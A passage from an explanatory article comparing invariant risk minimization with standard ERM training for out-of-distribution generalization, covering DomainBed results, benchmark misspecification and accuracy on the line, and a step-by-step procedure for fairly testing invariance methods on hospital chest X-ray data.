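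| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the rules. On four of the datasets, ERM also beat the best previously published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that larger networks, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning were responsible. Some of the apparent progress in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM.

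The average differences between IRM and ERM depend largely on two datasets. With training-environment validation, IRM's deficit comes mostly from DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, drawings and other images, where it scored 35.7% against 41.2% for ERM. On the other six datasets, the two methods were within about 1.3 points of each other. With test-environment validation, IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, without which it would trail ERM by about 1.8 points.

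Colored MNIST also shows how much the selection rule matters. Some IRM settings produced models that largely ignored colour, but validation images from the training environments have the same misleading colours, so the first rule ranks settings that use colour higher. Validating on a held-out environment does not solve this, because the dataset has only three environments. With one held out for testing and another for validation, IRM trains on a single environment, and its invariance requirement has no effect.

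### Evaluations since DomainBed

Later results have mostly matched DomainBed's. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that no domain generalization method consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or on WILDS, another collection of datasets with real shifts.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, does not reliably produce invariant features and can overfit to misleading ones, which agrees with the theoretical failures in the previous section. The paper proposes a variant of IRM that extrapolates the penalty beyond the training distributions, as if there were more varied environments. Its evidence comes from small simulated causal models and experiments with large networks.

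*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for IRM, from a comparison of methods on a version of Colored MNIST at two sample sizes. The last row of the table is for a network that received no colour information.

| Method | Accuracy in new environment, 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
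| Trained on grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The reported spread between runs implies a standard error for IRM's lead of about 1.5 points with 500 images and 0.7 points with 2,000, so the lead could be partly due to chance. Colour also did little damage in this version, since ERM reached 90% accuracy, compared with 17% in the original experiment. The paper suggests that IRM and similar methods work best when the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does, and that the shifts in DomainBed are usually subtler and involve many features at once.

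Results on text and clinical data are similar. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes software for testing models when the source of the data is related to the label, cites a 2021 case study in which IRM gained little over ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It adds that IRM's performance depends on sample size and on how common and strong the misleading correlation is. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data. Domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed, so that ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

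### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

If invariance helps only when misleading correlations weaken a lot or reverse, a benchmark without such shifts cannot show its benefit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks lack these shifts. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says a useful test requires that, in the new environment, the correlations between non-causal features and the label reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

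We can illustrate what "sufficiently" means with the earlier feature Z₃ = Y + noise, which alone gives 84.1% accuracy in every environment. Suppose a model predicts Y as the sign of Z₃ + b·Z₄, where Z₄ = kY + noise is a second feature, its noise is independent with variance 1, and k = 1 in training.

| Weight b on Z₄ | Training (k = 1) | New environment, k = 0.8 | New environment, k = 0 | New environment, k = −1 |
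|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

With k = 0.8, the models that do better in training also do better in the new environment, although Z₄ is less reliable there. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line because the two accuracies, plotted against each other, lie near a rising line. With k = 0 or k = −1, the order reverses. Ignoring Z₄ beats giving it equal weight once k falls below about 0.41, so the correlation does not have to change sign for the order to reverse.

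Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on misleading features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They therefore treat accuracy on the line as a sign that a benchmark is misspecified, meaning that it can't test what it is supposed to. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed this pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), those datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, where ERM has been hard to beat.

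*Spawrious* (2023) had criticized individual datasets on similar grounds. In a satellite-image dataset from WILDS, the test images come from later years but do not reverse the correlations in the training data. Two other common datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' hair colour, contain misleading correlations but no new environment. Colored MNIST has both misleading correlations and a new environment, but its images are too simple to resemble a practical problem.

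A rising line is not conclusive, however, because it also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose every model in the example gives Z₃ and Z₄ equal weight, and the models differ only in how much random error they add to the sum. Their accuracies rise and fall together even when k = 0, although a model that ignored Z₄ could do much better. A good audit must therefore include models that rely on the suspect feature to different degrees.

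A benchmark with a known reversal can show whether a method ignores a misleading feature, but not how often a hospital will encounter such a reversal. If most real shifts look like k = 0.8, ERM is the better default, and its success on the existing benchmarks is informative about ordinary use. The argument by Salaudeen and colleagues removes a reason to dismiss invariance, but it isn't evidence that IRM would outperform ERM on better benchmarks.

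Models with higher training-environment accuracy may do worse on part of a test set even when they do better on the whole set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a search for groups of test examples with this pattern, some of which contained more than half of the standard test set. Such a search will also pick up some examples by chance, so groups that make medical sense are more convincing. For example, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

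### A procedure for a fair test

A hospital group might want to know whether invariance training would make its X-ray classifier for collapsed lungs more reliable. Stanford HAI describes a dataset in which many images of this condition also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a network can learn to recognize the tube instead. A fair comparison with ERM could proceed as follows.

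1. **Hold out whole environments.** No patient from a test hospital should appear in training or tuning. Several test hospitals are necessary, because thousands of patients from one hospital still provide only one example of a shift. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win in at least four of five hospitals about 19% of the time.

2. **Fix the selection rule before looking at the test data.** Leaving out each training hospital in turn is a sensible default, with at least three training hospitals so that IRM always has two to compare. The rule can still fail if every training hospital has the same tube problem. Results from settings chosen on test data belong in a separate column, with the same small number of attempts for every method.

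3. **Tune ERM equally well.** Both methods should have the same network, pretraining, image augmentation, number of settings and number of repeated runs. Repeating the tuning as well as the training, as DomainBed did, shows how much of a difference is due to luck in the search.

4. **Measure the size and direction of the shift.** Someone should record which images show a tube and report how well the tube alone predicts the diagnosis in each hospital. The test should include hospitals where this relation stays the same, where it weakens, and where it disappears, such as one that supplies only images from before treatment. *OoD-Bench* (2022) similarly separates changes in correlations from what it calls diversity shift, where environments contain different kinds of input. With named variables, an analyst can also compute the smallest γ for which the anchor regression theorem would cover the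 observed change in means, if any γ would.

5. **Include reference models.** A model that always predicts the majority label shows whether a method has learned anything useful. Nastl and Hardt included one, and it revealed how little the causal features added in seven of their tasks. A network trained on images with the tubes masked gives an idea of how much a method could gain by ignoring them. If the test hospitals have labels to spare, a model trained only on those labels shows whether transferring a model is worthwhile at all.

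6. **Report every environment separately.** An average over hospitals can hide a large gain in one and small losses in the rest, as IRM's results on Colored MNIST did. The report should also include the worst hospital and the results for patients without tubes, since these are the patients whose collapsed lungs a tube detector would miss.
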